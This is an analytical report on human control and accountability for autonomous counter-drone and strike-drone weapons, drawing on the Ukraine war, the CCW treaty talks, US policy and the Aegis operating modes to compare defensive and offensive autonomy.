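# Human control and accountability for autonomous drones in defence and attack

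## Autonomous drones, counter-drone weapons and the four tests applied to them

Armed forces use automation both to shoot down drones and to attack with them. A counter-drone system combines sensors and software with weapons or jammers to detect and stop hostile drones. Its weapons may include interceptor drones, small aircraft that destroy other drones in flight. A strike drone hits people, vehicles or places on the ground or at sea, often by blowing itself up against them. Diplomats, soldiers and lawyers have argued for more than a decade over how much of either job people may hand to software. Two imagined cases suggest why many of them answer differently for defence and attack.

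Twenty drones fly at an air base at night. This is a saturation attack, in which there are more incoming weapons than the defender can handle one by one, so the officer on duty sets the base's guns to automatic. Software then picks a drone, aims, fires and moves to the next, while the officer watches a screen and can stop the firing at any point. Nobody is aboard the drones, and the sky around the base is otherwise empty.

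In the other case, a pilot is flying a strike drone towards a town and searching through its camera for a military truck. A jammer cuts the radio link before the pilot finds the truck, and nobody can call the drone back. Depending on how the makers and the unit set it up, the drone may crash, or it may keep searching by itself for something shaped like a military truck, in streets that also hold delivery vans.

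Drones still usually crash when they lose contact with their operator. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes most uncrewed systems as useless without that contact. Bondar and Mande regard this dependence as the critical weakness of today's drones, and autonomy as the solution.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

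An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. (An engagement is one use of force against one target, from detection to effect.) This definition follows the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It depends on what the weapon does, not on its appearance or whether it uses artificial intelligence, so a purely mechanical device can qualify. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view, since the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many scholars share it. They also find it very broad, because it includes missile-interception systems, missiles that home on radar transmitters, and even landmines. This breadth is useful for comparing defence with attack, because the same definition covers a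 ship's gun and a hunting drone, and anyone who wants to treat them differently has to give a reason.

Most military drones fall outside the definition because people steer them remotely and decide what they hit. Bondar and Mande estimate that a typical Ukrainian or Russian mission with one such drone takes three to six people, including the pilot, a payload engineer and a commander who decides whether to strike.

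A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, even if it guides itself to them. In drones this often means terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a vehicle on the video and onboard software steers the last part of the flight, so jamming in the final seconds has little effect. If the pilot in the town example had marked the truck before the link failed, the drone would have been carrying out the pilot's choice.

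It is not always clear how specifically a person must select a target for a weapon to count as semi-autonomous. The Department of Defense accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a selected group, but not a model of tank. A weapon ordered to destroy a particular column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while one ordered to destroy any tank of a given model within ten kilometres is autonomous. Diplomats have drawn much the same line in treaty talks under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The talks' expert group wrote in a draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), that a weapon can still count as autonomous when a person has set the parameters of its targets. In September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair added that a weapon that chooses its own targets within a class falls within the group's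 description.

Whether some weapons count as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how crews use them. The American directive classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because procedures make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a crew launches the same missile on a vague report, the missile may select a target from among objects that nobody picked.

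An operator-supervised weapon, such as the guns at the air base, is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and stop an engagement. The guns are still autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, because the officer never selects which drones they fire at.

People in the field usually describe human control in terms of a loop, the cycle from finding a target to attacking it. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until that person acts, "on the loop" if it attacks by itself while the person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if it attacks by itself and the person cannot step in. The officer at the base is on the loop. The drone pilot is in the loop until the link fails, and is then out of the loop if the drone keeps hunting.

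These labels record whether a person is present, but not what that person decides. Someone who has studied a building for an hour is in the loop, and so is someone who has four seconds to accept or refuse a box that software drew on a screen. An officer who is strictly out of the loop may have decided nearly everything beforehand by choosing an area of empty sea, a ten-minute period and one type of missile. Lundgren and Wood therefore prefer to ask which functions run without a person, and they use a military breakdown of an attack into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. They are much less concerned about software that tracks a vehicle after a person has identified it than about software that finds the vehicle and then hands the tracking to a person.

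The choice of functions also matters in the treaty talks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a civil-society bulletin, records a long dispute in September 2025 over the word "identify". The chair's text at that time described weapons that can "select and engage" a target, and by December the draft used "identify, select, and engage". Read literally, the longer list excludes a weapon that chooses which objects to hit after a person has confirmed what each one is. Bondar and Mande add that the choice may be made far from the drone. Battlefield software can merge sensor feeds and assign targets, so a pilot who is in the loop may be flying at something a program picked.

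### The four tests

Arguments over these weapons mostly concern control, accountability, law and escalation. These are separate tests, so a weapon can do well on one and badly on another.

A person controls a weapon if they have enough understanding, time and power over it for its use of force to count as their decision. This is usually called meaningful human control, and theorists disagree about how much of each element it requires. The officer at the base can press a stop button but may have very little time to do so. The drone's pilot had plenty of time before launch but has no power over the drone after the jamming. American policy partly covers the pilot's case. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended must break off or request the operator's input. A drone without a link cannot request input, so it must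 break off if it cannot finish within those limits. If it can, the policy lets it continue.

If the drone does carry on and kills the driver of a delivery van, it is unclear who answers for the death. The pilot did not choose the van, the commander ordered an attack on a truck, and the programmers had never heard of the town where it happened. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no one can fairly be held responsible for a harm because no one intended it or could foresee it. According to the Turkish news outlet Anews, the user of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The Department of Defense requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take care, but they can do so and still kill the van driver. The same problem arises if the guns at the base bring down a friendly helicopter.

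The legal test asks whether the people using the weapon can comply with the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. They must attack only military targets (distinction), avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality), and take feasible steps to limit that harm (precautions). Many states must also examine whether a new weapon is lawful before anyone uses it, a process called a weapons review. These obligations already apply, whatever the outcome of the treaty talks. Compliance seems easier for the base, because a hostile drone is a military object with nobody inside, but falling wreckage can still harm civilians.

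Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not, and the test is whether the weapon makes it more likely. A strike drone that has lost its link might cross a border and hit a third country. An automatic gun might fire on a crewed aircraft during a crisis in which neither government wanted shots fired. Drones have already widened the area of the war in Ukraine. *Ukrainian long-range strikes spreading across globe* (Arab News, 2026) reports an analysis by the news agency AFP, which found that Ukraine had made nearly 500 strikes on targets more than 500 kilometres away in 2026, more than in the first four years of the war combined. People ordered those strikes, so they are not evidence that autonomy escalates wars, but they suggest how far from the front an autonomous drone could now hit the wrong target.

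### Defence and attack as roles

Lundgren and Wood doubt that hardware can be cleanly sorted into defensive and offensive weapons, because so much depends on use. They accept mobility as a rough guide, since a gun fixed to a ship or base will mostly defend it, while attacking weapons generally have to travel. Even this guide fails for small drones, because a fast quadcopter with a camera and an explosive charge can ram another drone or dive on a lorry. The vision model that keeps the target in the middle of the picture can track either, given suitable training images. There are engineering limits, since catching a fast drone requires speed and attacking a bunker requires a heavy charge, but between those extremes the same airframe and software could serve both roles.

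The UN expert group reached a compatible position in a different way. Its chair recorded in September 2026 that the group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what the system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to base it on the system's design purpose. A manufacturer therefore cannot exclude a weapon from the description by calling it defensive.

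If defenders may accept looser human control than attackers, something about the defensive role has to justify it. The air base is a misleading test of this because other features of the case also favour looser control: nobody was aboard the targets, the airspace was clear, and the warning was short. These features often accompany defence, but any of them can be missing. If the base were in a city, the wreckage would fall on houses. On one night in late November 2026, Ukrainian defenders stopped 101 of 140 Russian drones. The Ukrainian Air Force recorded hits at 27 locations and falling debris at 13 more, according to UA.NEWS's *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down* (2026). An attack can also have favourable features. For example, a strike drone sent against an uncrewed radar on an uninhabited island threatens fewer bystanders than most air defence does. The main dispute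 is whether the defensive role itself does anything to justify looser control once these features are set aside.

### From ship guns to the war in Ukraine

Navies have had automatic defences since the 1970s. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, can search for incoming missiles, track them and fire without a separate command for each target, because a missile may arrive too fast for a crew to react. In 2012 the earlier version of the Department of Defense's directive exempted some weapons of this sort from the senior approval that other autonomous weapons needed. The exemption covered human-supervised weapons defending crewed bases and vehicles against saturation attacks, or attacks that left little time to respond. These weapons could not select humans as targets, so defensive use alone was not enough to qualify.

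Soon afterwards, in 2013, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Article 36, a British group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". States began discussing the subject under the CCW the following year. In a United Nations (2026) transcript of a later meeting, the expert group's chair says the group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains elements of a possible agreement. In November the treaty's review conference in Geneva gave the group two more years to work on these elements, and left open whether the result will be legally binding.

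By then drones had become the usual means of attack in Ukraine. CSIS estimates that drones fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. In October 2025 Russia launched nearly 24 Shahed-type drones for every cruise or ballistic missile (about 5,300 drones and 222 missiles). These propeller-driven drones fly long distances and explode at their target.

The ratio of drones to missiles has since held or risen slightly. Clément Molin, a French open-source analyst, counted 64,000 long-range drones and 2,500 missiles from January to the end of November 2026, or about 26 to one. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reported his figures in *Русия е хвърлила 84 000 управляеми авиобомби срещу Украйна през 2026 г* (2026). *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026), by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, gives a closely matching count of at least 57,549 drones up to October, though both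 counts probably rely on the same Ukrainian military reports. Launch counts overstate the damage, since Molin estimates that 15 to 20 per cent of the drones got through, compared with nearly half of the missiles. He also counted 84,000 guided bombs, almost all of which hit.

Ukraine also launches many drones at Russia. Russia's defence ministry claims to have destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November 2026, including 1,441 in a single twelve-hour night, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026). Nobody outside the ministry can easily check these figures, but if the figure for that night is roughly right, the defenders were dealing with about two drones a minute.

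Drones are now also used to shoot down other drones. In February 2026 a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman credited interceptor drones with one in three enemy drones shot down, according to UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors destroy every third enemy drone* (2026). The totals are harder to trust. *Ukraine doubles supplies of interceptor drones for air defense* (2026) reports the defence ministry's claim of more than 33,000 kills by interceptors in March, while Texty gives just over 3,500 for May. The two figures are very unlikely to count the same thing. The larger one must consist mostly of small front-line drones, because Russia launched only about 36,400 long-range drones in the first half of the year.

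None of these figures measures autonomy. Bondar and Mande describe automatic target recognition and help with navigation as routine in Ukraine, but they contradict themselves on more advanced autonomy. They write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy in drones, then later in the same paper that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. It is often impossible to tell from public information how much a person did in a particular attack.

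The number and speed of Russian drones put pressure on the people defending against them. In the week of 22 to 28 November 2026, Russia launched about 273 drones a day, nearly 60 per cent of them with jet engines, according to Ukrainian General Staff figures in *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* from UA.NEWS. The defenders stopped 77 per cent of the jet-powered drones and 91 per cent of the slower types. A faster drone also leaves the person watching the screen less time to decide.

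## How a counter-drone engagement works and how much time a person has

A counter-drone engagement has to fit between the moment a sensor first detects the drone and the moment when stopping it would be too late to protect anything, so a faster drone leaves less time. Militaries divide that interval into steps. Lundgren and Wood's breakdown runs from finding to assessing, but with drones it helps to separate what an object is (classify) from whose it is (identify). That gives seven steps: detect, track, classify, identify, decide, engage and assess.

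### The steps of an engagement

Machines do almost all of the detection. Ordinary air-surveillance radars filter out small, slow objects because many of them are birds. Designers tune counter-drone radars to look for those objects, according to *The Unmanned Challenge*, an article in the Indian defence magazine FORCE. Better radars also measure the frequency shift that spinning rotor blades produce, which helps to tell a drone from a bird. Radio receivers pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot and compare them with a library of known types, but they cannot detect a drone that flies without a radio link. In Ukraine, microphone arrays, satellites and civilians reporting through a chatbot also feed information into Delta, the Ukrainian forces' battlefield software, according to CSIS. In November 2026 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, warned that jet drones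 making a silent final approach might get past some of the microphones, as Vivdych (2026) reported in *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past*. People place the sensors and set their sensitivity, and a more sensitive setting finds drones sooner but causes more false alarms.

Software then links successive detections into a track with a position, speed and heading. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) reports that Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers, can track more than 100 targets. When drones fly close together or cross paths, the software may swap their tracks. If two sensors disagree about a drone's position, it may appear on the screen as two drones. Operators can merge duplicate tracks or drop false ones.

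The software classifies the object by its speed, size and rotor signature, and by the camera picture if the view is clear. An operator can look at the same picture, but at night or in fog it may show very little. Russia takes advantage of this by sending foam-and-plywood decoys, which make up about a third of its mass attacks according to an estimate cited in Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026). A defender who can't tell a decoy from an armed drone in time has to shoot at both.

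Identification is the most dangerous step to get wrong, and mistakes have led crews to shoot down an airliner and friendly jets. Military aircraft usually carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query. Many small drones carry none, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence that a drone is hostile. Crews therefore depend on knowing where their own side is flying. Delta tracks whose drone is where, and Ukraine has placed its interceptor crews under regional air-defence commands that coordinate them with crewed aircraft and missile batteries, as 24 Канал reported in *Дроны-перехватчики сбивают почти половину "Шахедов* in May 2026. If a commander has cleared the airspace, most of the identification is done before any drone appears.

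The next step is to decide whether to engage. Software can rank the threats and propose a weapon for each. In the sequence that The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* gives for American units, staff recheck the classification and identity, then approve the engagement under the law and the rules of engagement. In an automatic mode, people no longer take this step for each individual target. When a person does make the decision, the usual risk is that they accept the software's proposal without really checking it.

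During the engagement, the machine aims or steers, and how much control the person still has depends on the weapon. Assessment follows, and JAPCC's *Defensive Counter-Air Operations*, from a NATO-linked air power centre, lists three possible results: an all-clear, another attempt, or a warning to the places under threat. A crew may mistake smoke for a kill and move on while the drone keeps flying. Video is mainly useful after the engagement. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) claims that units recorded all 408,000 of that year's hits in Delta and that Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, verified them. These records help count hits, but a gunner in the middle of a raid can't use them to decide whether to fire again.

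### The time budget

A simple formula gives the time available for all of this:

T = (detection range − last safe engagement range) / drone speed

The last safe engagement range is the closest a drone can get to the defended site before the crew must have stopped it. Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres per second, a radar detects it at 5 kilometres, and the crew must stop it by 1 kilometre. The drone covers those 4 kilometres in 80 seconds. If one person needs 15 seconds to approve each target, that person can approve five in that time. In a raid of twenty drones arriving together, the other fifteen reach the 1-kilometre line before anyone has reviewed them.

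The operator can avoid this by approving targets in groups. A single 15-second decision could cover all twenty drones, or under a second per drone. That may be adequate if twenty similar objects are approaching in formation from enemy territory, but it is much worse if one of the tracks is a helicopter, because the operator has approved the group without examining each track.

The figure of five targets is too high because it assumes the person can spend all 80 seconds deciding. An interceptor drone flying at 190 kilometres an hour takes about 19 seconds to get from the site to the 1-kilometre line, so someone has to launch it that much earlier. That leaves the person about 61 seconds, enough to clear four targets. A second attempt after a miss would take up more of that time.

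However, the defender chooses several of the inputs. Four operators who divided the twenty targets neatly could clear them all in 80 seconds. One operator would need 300 seconds, which at this speed requires detection at 16 kilometres instead of 5. The shortage of time therefore depends partly on how many sensors and operators the defender has paid for. A government that cites it as a reason for automatic fire can be asked whether more sensors or operators could have eased it.

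Extra time is harder to gain against faster drones. Censor.NET's *Jet-powered Shahed is not just weapon of destruction* gives a speed of 250 kilometres an hour for a conventional Shahed and 600 for a jet version. The conventional Shahed covers the same 4 kilometres in 58 seconds, which is enough time for three approvals, while the jet version covers them in 24 seconds, enough for one. To give one operator 300 seconds against the jet version, a sensor would have to detect it about 51 kilometres away.

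Reports from Ukraine suggest that the change has been even sharper for some crews. The Times, as relayed in UNN's *Russian jet-powered UAVs are making Ukraine’s mobile air defense teams ineffective*, put the reaction time of mobile gun teams at about 60 seconds against the older drones and about six against the jets. Kyrylo Sazonov, a Ukrainian serviceman, gave the same numbers in 24 Канал's *Чому реактивні дрони не збивають на кордоні*, and said he had heard the 60-second figure from other soldiers. That figure closely matches the 4-kilometre example, but a jet about 2.4 times as fast should cut the time only to roughly 25 seconds. For six seconds to be right, the distance over which the gunners can see and hit the drone must also have shrunk, to about 1 kilometre. Height is a plausible reason, since jet drones can fly well above the reach of a machine gun. The figures may also be rough.

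A large attack can make it seem that people had less time to review targets than they did. On the November night when Russia claimed to have shot down about two drones a minute, one person approving a target every 15 seconds could in principle have kept up. In practice, drones would not reach one screen at such an even rate. National totals are therefore a poor guide to whether people had time to review their targets, which depends on how many drones reach one crew at once.

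### What the crew fires, and whether they can stop it

A person who has approved a target may still learn something that changes their mind. How much good that does depends on the weapon.

| Means of defeat | Can the crew call it off? | Main danger to bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | They can stop firing, but not recall the shells | Stray rounds and wreckage |
| Missiles | Only some types, by destroying or diverting them in flight | Warhead fragments and wreckage |
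| Interceptor drones | Usually, while the pilot has a link and time to turn away | Wreckage, or a missed interceptor coming down with its explosive |
| Nets | Not once fired, though a drone carrying a net can turn back | A drone that falls with its payload intact |
| Lasers | Yes, until the beam has done its damage | Burning wreckage, and eye injuries from a stray beam |
| Microwaves | They can stop transmitting, but a pulse acts at once | Damage to other electronics in the beam |
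| Jamming | They can switch it off, but the drone may not recover | Loss of radio or satellite navigation, and a drone that crashes anywhere |

A laser has to stay on one spot, usually for a few seconds, so an operator can interrupt it partway through. A microwave pulse can disable several drones at once, which makes it attractive against a large raid, but it also hits any friendly drone in the beam.

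*Soft Kill* (2026), a survey by the specialist blog Norsk Luftvern, describes the most widely deployed counter-drone systems as ones that block control links, feed false satellite signals, throw nets or emit microwaves. It notes that wreckage is the only definitive proof of success, so a crew that jams a drone may not know whether it has worked. Jamming a radio control link also works only against drones that need one, as *New Generation of Counter UAS Systems*, a paper for a NATO research meeting, explains. It does not stop a strike drone that finds its target by itself or whose pilot steers it through a fibre-optic cable. Autonomous attack drones therefore push defenders towards guns, missiles and interceptors, which leave wreckage.

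Watling and Bronk conclude in *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems* that no single sensor or method of stopping drones works everywhere and that forces need to combine them. Price affects the combination. Military Times puts a Patriot missile at over $3 million, a Shahed at as little as $35,000 and a Ukrainian interceptor drone at $3,000 to $5,000. The interceptor's main attraction is its price, but it also helps human control, because a pilot can usually break off an approach, whereas a gunner can't call back rounds already fired.

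### Operating modes on ships and at missile batteries

Most larger air-defence weapons offer the crew several settings, and the same weapon can be semi-autonomous in one and autonomous in another. Scharre and Horowitz's *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) reports that at least 30 countries have defensive systems with a human-supervised autonomous mode. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the weapons that can already select and engage targets under defined conditions.

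Phalanx has the simplest arrangement. Once the crew puts the gun in automatic mode, they can only hold its fire or let it continue. Patriot, the American army's long-range missile battery, can wait for an operator to order each launch or launch by itself unless someone intervenes. Iron Dome, the Israeli system against short-range rockets, calculates where each rocket will land and normally does not fire at those heading for open ground. Its crew generally authorises launches, although public accounts differ on how much it can do without them.

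*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) distinguishes automated control modules, which follow a fixed sequence, from autonomous ones, which choose among courses of action according to what their sensors detect. Both kinds make the whole system more complex for the people who run it, and Bode and Watts don't think autonomous modules are always harder to supervise.

Aegis gives the captain the most say over what the automation will do. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier and defence official, describes it in detail in *Army of None* (2018). The system has four settings:

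- In manual, the crew carries out the engagement against each radar track.
- In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution and a person decides whether to fire.
- In Auto SM, the computer does more of the preparation, but a person still has to act before anything launches.
- In Auto-Special, the computer fires at whatever meets its parameters unless a person stops it.

Only Auto-Special makes the ship an autonomous weapon as the American directive defines the term. The captain can apply different settings to different types of threat through written rules, which the navy calls "doctrine". One rule might apply Auto SM to aircraft, so that a person confirms every shot, while another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give less warning.

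The crew starts writing these rules months before a deployment. A board of officers and senior sailors who work on Aegis considers the mission, the intelligence and the region, and recommends a set of rules to the captain. On arrival, the crew switches the rules on with the weapons physically disabled to see whether normal traffic would trigger them. Rules for a saturation attack go into a package that the captain can activate with one button. Only the captain, or an officer the captain has authorized in writing, may activate them. When missiles are in the air, the captain is therefore choosing between rules the crew has already tested. The time available for a single shot matters less because much of the deciding happened weeks earlier.

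Captain Galluch, who had commanded an Aegis destroyer, showed Scharre how this works in a simulator. In manual mode, his team went from target to launch in well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds, but only after an officer had turned a key that connects power to the weapons. The officer turned it back immediately afterwards. In the last run, the team destroyed a missile in flight after launching it. This was a controlled demonstration with a practised team and an expected target, so it is better evidence of what the controls allow than of how a tired crew would use them.

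Galluch was content to handle one or two threats entirely by hand. He wanted the automatic rules for a crowded fight, when a watch of ten or twelve people could overlook a missile because they are also directing fighters, fending off patrol boats and launching a helicopter. His case for automation depends more on how many things are happening at once than on how fast any one of them happens.

Patriot crews in 2003 had much less influence over their automation. They could choose among a few modes, but designers had written the rules for those modes years before, and Scharre suspects that operators did not always understand the reasoning behind them. Two batteries can therefore both have an officer "on the loop" even though only one of them helped decide what the computer would shoot at.

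It is unclear how far the Aegis arrangement can apply to other systems. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a post by Michael Carey for West Point's Lieber Institute, argues that it suits a warship because a warship is slow, mostly defensive and has many people per machine. For a swarm of attacking drones, the right rule might change from one block to the next. Two of Carey's three reasons, speed and staffing, do not depend on whether a system is defensive. A well-staffed air base resembles a warship in both respects, but a two-person gun truck racing between villages does not, although it is just as defensive.

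Commanders can also tighten control without changing the software. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece, recommends that an autonomous weapon in a dense city operate under "weapons hold", which it describes as a status requiring a person to authorise each engagement. But each authorisation uses some of the seconds available.

### Interceptor drones and gun turrets

Ukraine's interceptor drones began as remotely piloted weapons, and many still are. A radar finds the target, a crew launches the interceptor towards it, and a pilot using the interceptor's camera chases the target, then rams it or detonates the interceptor beside it. This depends on communications. In October 2026, speed limits on the Starlink terminals that carry control signals for some interceptors slowed the drones so much that they could not reliably catch Russian jet drones, according to officials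 cited in Fakti.bg's *Russia surprises Ukraine with jet drones*.

Most claims of greater autonomy come from people with a reason to make them. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a system that he said automates "95%" of an interception and had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. According to his account in Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, the operator watches the targets, selects one and orders the strike, and the drone guides itself only after that. It is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon, because the 5% left to the operator includes choosing the target.

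Focus' *Неслись на 190 км/ч* gives further details from the minister's video. Software flew the interceptor for roughly the last hundred metres, with the interceptor moving at up to 192 kilometres an hour and the Shahed at only 93. If the interceptor was chasing from behind, that final stretch lasted about four seconds, and neither account mentions a command to abort during it. The target was flying at well under half the speed that Censor.NET gives for a conventional Shahed, so the test provides little evidence about jets.

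The Cipher Brief's opinion essay *Human vs. Machine* describes Octopus, an interceptor that Ukraine developed with British help, as designed to find and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. That would make it an operator-supervised weapon, like the guns at the air base. The essay argues that insisting on individual approval during a saturation attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. The short time available makes this plausible for large, simultaneous raids, but the essay offers no trial results comparing the two ways of operating. Units may also use the drone differently from the way the essay says it was designed to work.

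It is even harder to tell how much control people have over gun turrets. Focus mentions Sky Sentinel turrets with artificial intelligence in the Kharkiv region, which Fedorov had presented as autonomous air defence. In UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*, Ukraine's General Staff also lists Skynex, Skyranger and Terrahawk Paladin, newer guns from German and British manufacturers, and the older German Gepard, but does not say how many shots a person approved. Bode and Watts quote a complaint that defence companies emphasise autonomy to buyers but downplay it at the United Nations. A ministry raising money for air defence has a similar incentive to emphasise it.

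### How many drones the defenders stop

Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 90 per cent in March 2026 (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). Interceptor drones played a growing part. Commander-in-chief Oleksandr Syrskyi credited them with more than 70 per cent of the Shaheds downed over Kyiv in February. In May, the Air Force's Yurii Cherevashenko said they accounted for about 40 per cent of all aerial targets destroyed nationwide.

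Their success rate is less certain. President Zelenskyy spoke of an average above 60 per cent in late 2025. Syrskyi's figures for February, also in Military Times, were about 6,300 flights and more than 1,500 drones destroyed, or roughly one kill for every four flights. Both may be right if many flights never reached a target. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that flights rose by nearly 55 per cent in March. Starting from Syrskyi's count, that would be just under 10,000 flights, far too few to account for the defence ministry's 33,000 kills that month.

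Jet-powered drones then reversed some of the progress. Russia launched about 350 of them in June, 1,500 in July and 2,800 in August. The General Staff claimed that Ukraine stopped 75 per cent of Shahed-type drones in October (4,859 of 6,473), including 89 per cent of the conventional ones and 66 per cent of the jets, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down* gives an overall figure of 83 per cent for 22 to 28 November. Part of that rise comes from a change in what the staff counted, because the November total includes decoys and the October one apparently doesn't. The figures for jets are easier to compare, and they rose from 66 to 77 per cent.

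Other estimates of the interception rate for jet drones are mostly lower. The General Staff's own three-month average against one common model, the Geran-4, was nearly 60 per cent, and Zelenskyy told the BBC in November that Ukraine was stopping about 70 per cent of jets, as UA.News reported in *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026). Interceptor crews told the BBC that some of the drones had become too fast for their interceptors. Piloted fighter aircraft now do much of the intercepting. In the last week of November, 255 jets and roughly 70 slower drones got past the defences, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). Jets therefore made up about 78 per cent of the drones that got through, well above their share of launches.

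At the front, where the drones are smaller and far more numerous, the General Staff claimed to have stopped 7,225 of 7,947 Lancet and Molniya attack drones, or 91 per cent, in the week to 4 November. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) cautions that this covers only seven days and doesn't show which weapons stopped the drones. Nearly all the Ukrainian figures lack this breakdown by weapon, and they often include drones brought down by jamming, so they can't yet show that looser human control stops more drones.

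## How an autonomous strike works and where it picks the wrong target

A crew attacking with drones usually has more time than a crew defending against them. It can watch a road for hours before launching, and it can wait until the next day if the situation is unclear. But it has difficulty staying in contact with the drone after launch. If it expects to lose contact, it has to make its last decision earlier, so more can change between that decision and the impact.

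### Three ways to share the work with software

In the simplest design, a pilot locks the drone onto a target, such as a truck, and terminal guidance finishes the flight. The software finds the patch of each new video frame that best matches what the pilot marked and steers to keep it in the centre, without needing to recognise the object as a truck. The lock-on is the last human decision. When jamming cuts the link, the lock-on often comes hundreds of metres before impact, according to Michael Carey's post for the Lieber Institute. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds, which is long enough for a bus to pull up beside the truck or for the driver to get out and surrender. The pilot may be able to break off the attack, but only if the link still works.

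The tracker can also switch to the wrong vehicle. If the truck passes behind a tree or through smoke, the best match in the next frame may be the car behind it. The pilot may also have marked the wrong vehicle in a blurred picture, and good guidance then makes that mistake more likely to kill someone. Until the summer of 2026, neither side used machine vision at scale except to lock on to targets that a person had picked, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an exiled Russian news outlet's summary of a New York Times investigation.

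A person gives a searching drone an area and a class of target, such as military trucks, and the drone finds a target by itself. It may navigate by comparing the ground below with stored photographs. A classifier, which is software trained on labelled pictures, then scores how closely each object in view resembles the target class. The drone attacks once a score passes a threshold.

The last human decision comes at launch or, if the communication link lasts that long, when the drone starts its search. It is possible that nobody has yet seen the truck it will hit. The search may last minutes or hours, and a street that was empty at launch can fill with people leaving work. The drone attacks when its software is confident enough that it has found a target, and quite possibly an engineer set that confidence threshold months earlier. With a lower threshold, the drone misses fewer camouflaged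 trucks but attacks more delivery vans by mistake.

A group of drones can search in the same way and divide the targets among themselves. In a typical scheme, each drone reports the objects it has detected and its distance from them, and a shared rule assigns one drone to each object so that they don't all attack the same truck. If defenders shoot down a drone, the rule assigns its target to another. The commander still makes the last decision at launch, but that decision determines less than it does with a single drone because nobody can predict which drone will attack which object. One drone's false identification can also send a second drone to attack something its own camera has barely examined, and blame is harder to trace when several drones contributed to the choice.

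Working swarms are much rarer than announcements of them. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, reviewed systems that Russian developers presented in August 2025 and concluded that both sides' drones still relied mainly on operators. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* had similarly concluded in June 2025 that drones with machine learning generally still needed an operator to identify the target and people to retrain the software for new surroundings. Both assessments are over a year old, and the most detailed evidence of autonomous strikes is more recent.

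### Jamming, cables and the shortage of pilots

A drone's receiver has to pick out the pilot's signal from other signals on the same frequencies. As the drone flies away from its pilot and towards a jammer near the target, the pilot's signal gets weaker and the jammer's gets stronger. Bondar and Mande's CSIS paper also lists terrain, distance and the curvature of the earth as things that can break the link. A drone that descends to attack is more likely to lose the signal behind a hill or a building. The pilot therefore tends to lose contact in the last part of the flight, when they would have the clearest view of what the drone is about to hit.

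Terminal guidance gets around jamming over short distances. If the jammer reaches further, the pilot has to lock on from further away, when a truck is only a few pixels wide and easier to confuse with something else. If it reaches far enough, the link fails before the pilot can see the target at all. The crew then has to give up the attack, send the drone to fixed coordinates, or let software look for the target.

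Breaking Defense (2025) reports an estimate by Bondar that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage a target from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At those rates, a crew would need five to ten ordinary drones for each success, but fewer than two with the software. However, the estimate is for navigation, and a person can still pick the target when software flies the drone, so it is a poor argument for letting software pick targets. It also does not show how many failed attacks hit the wrong thing.

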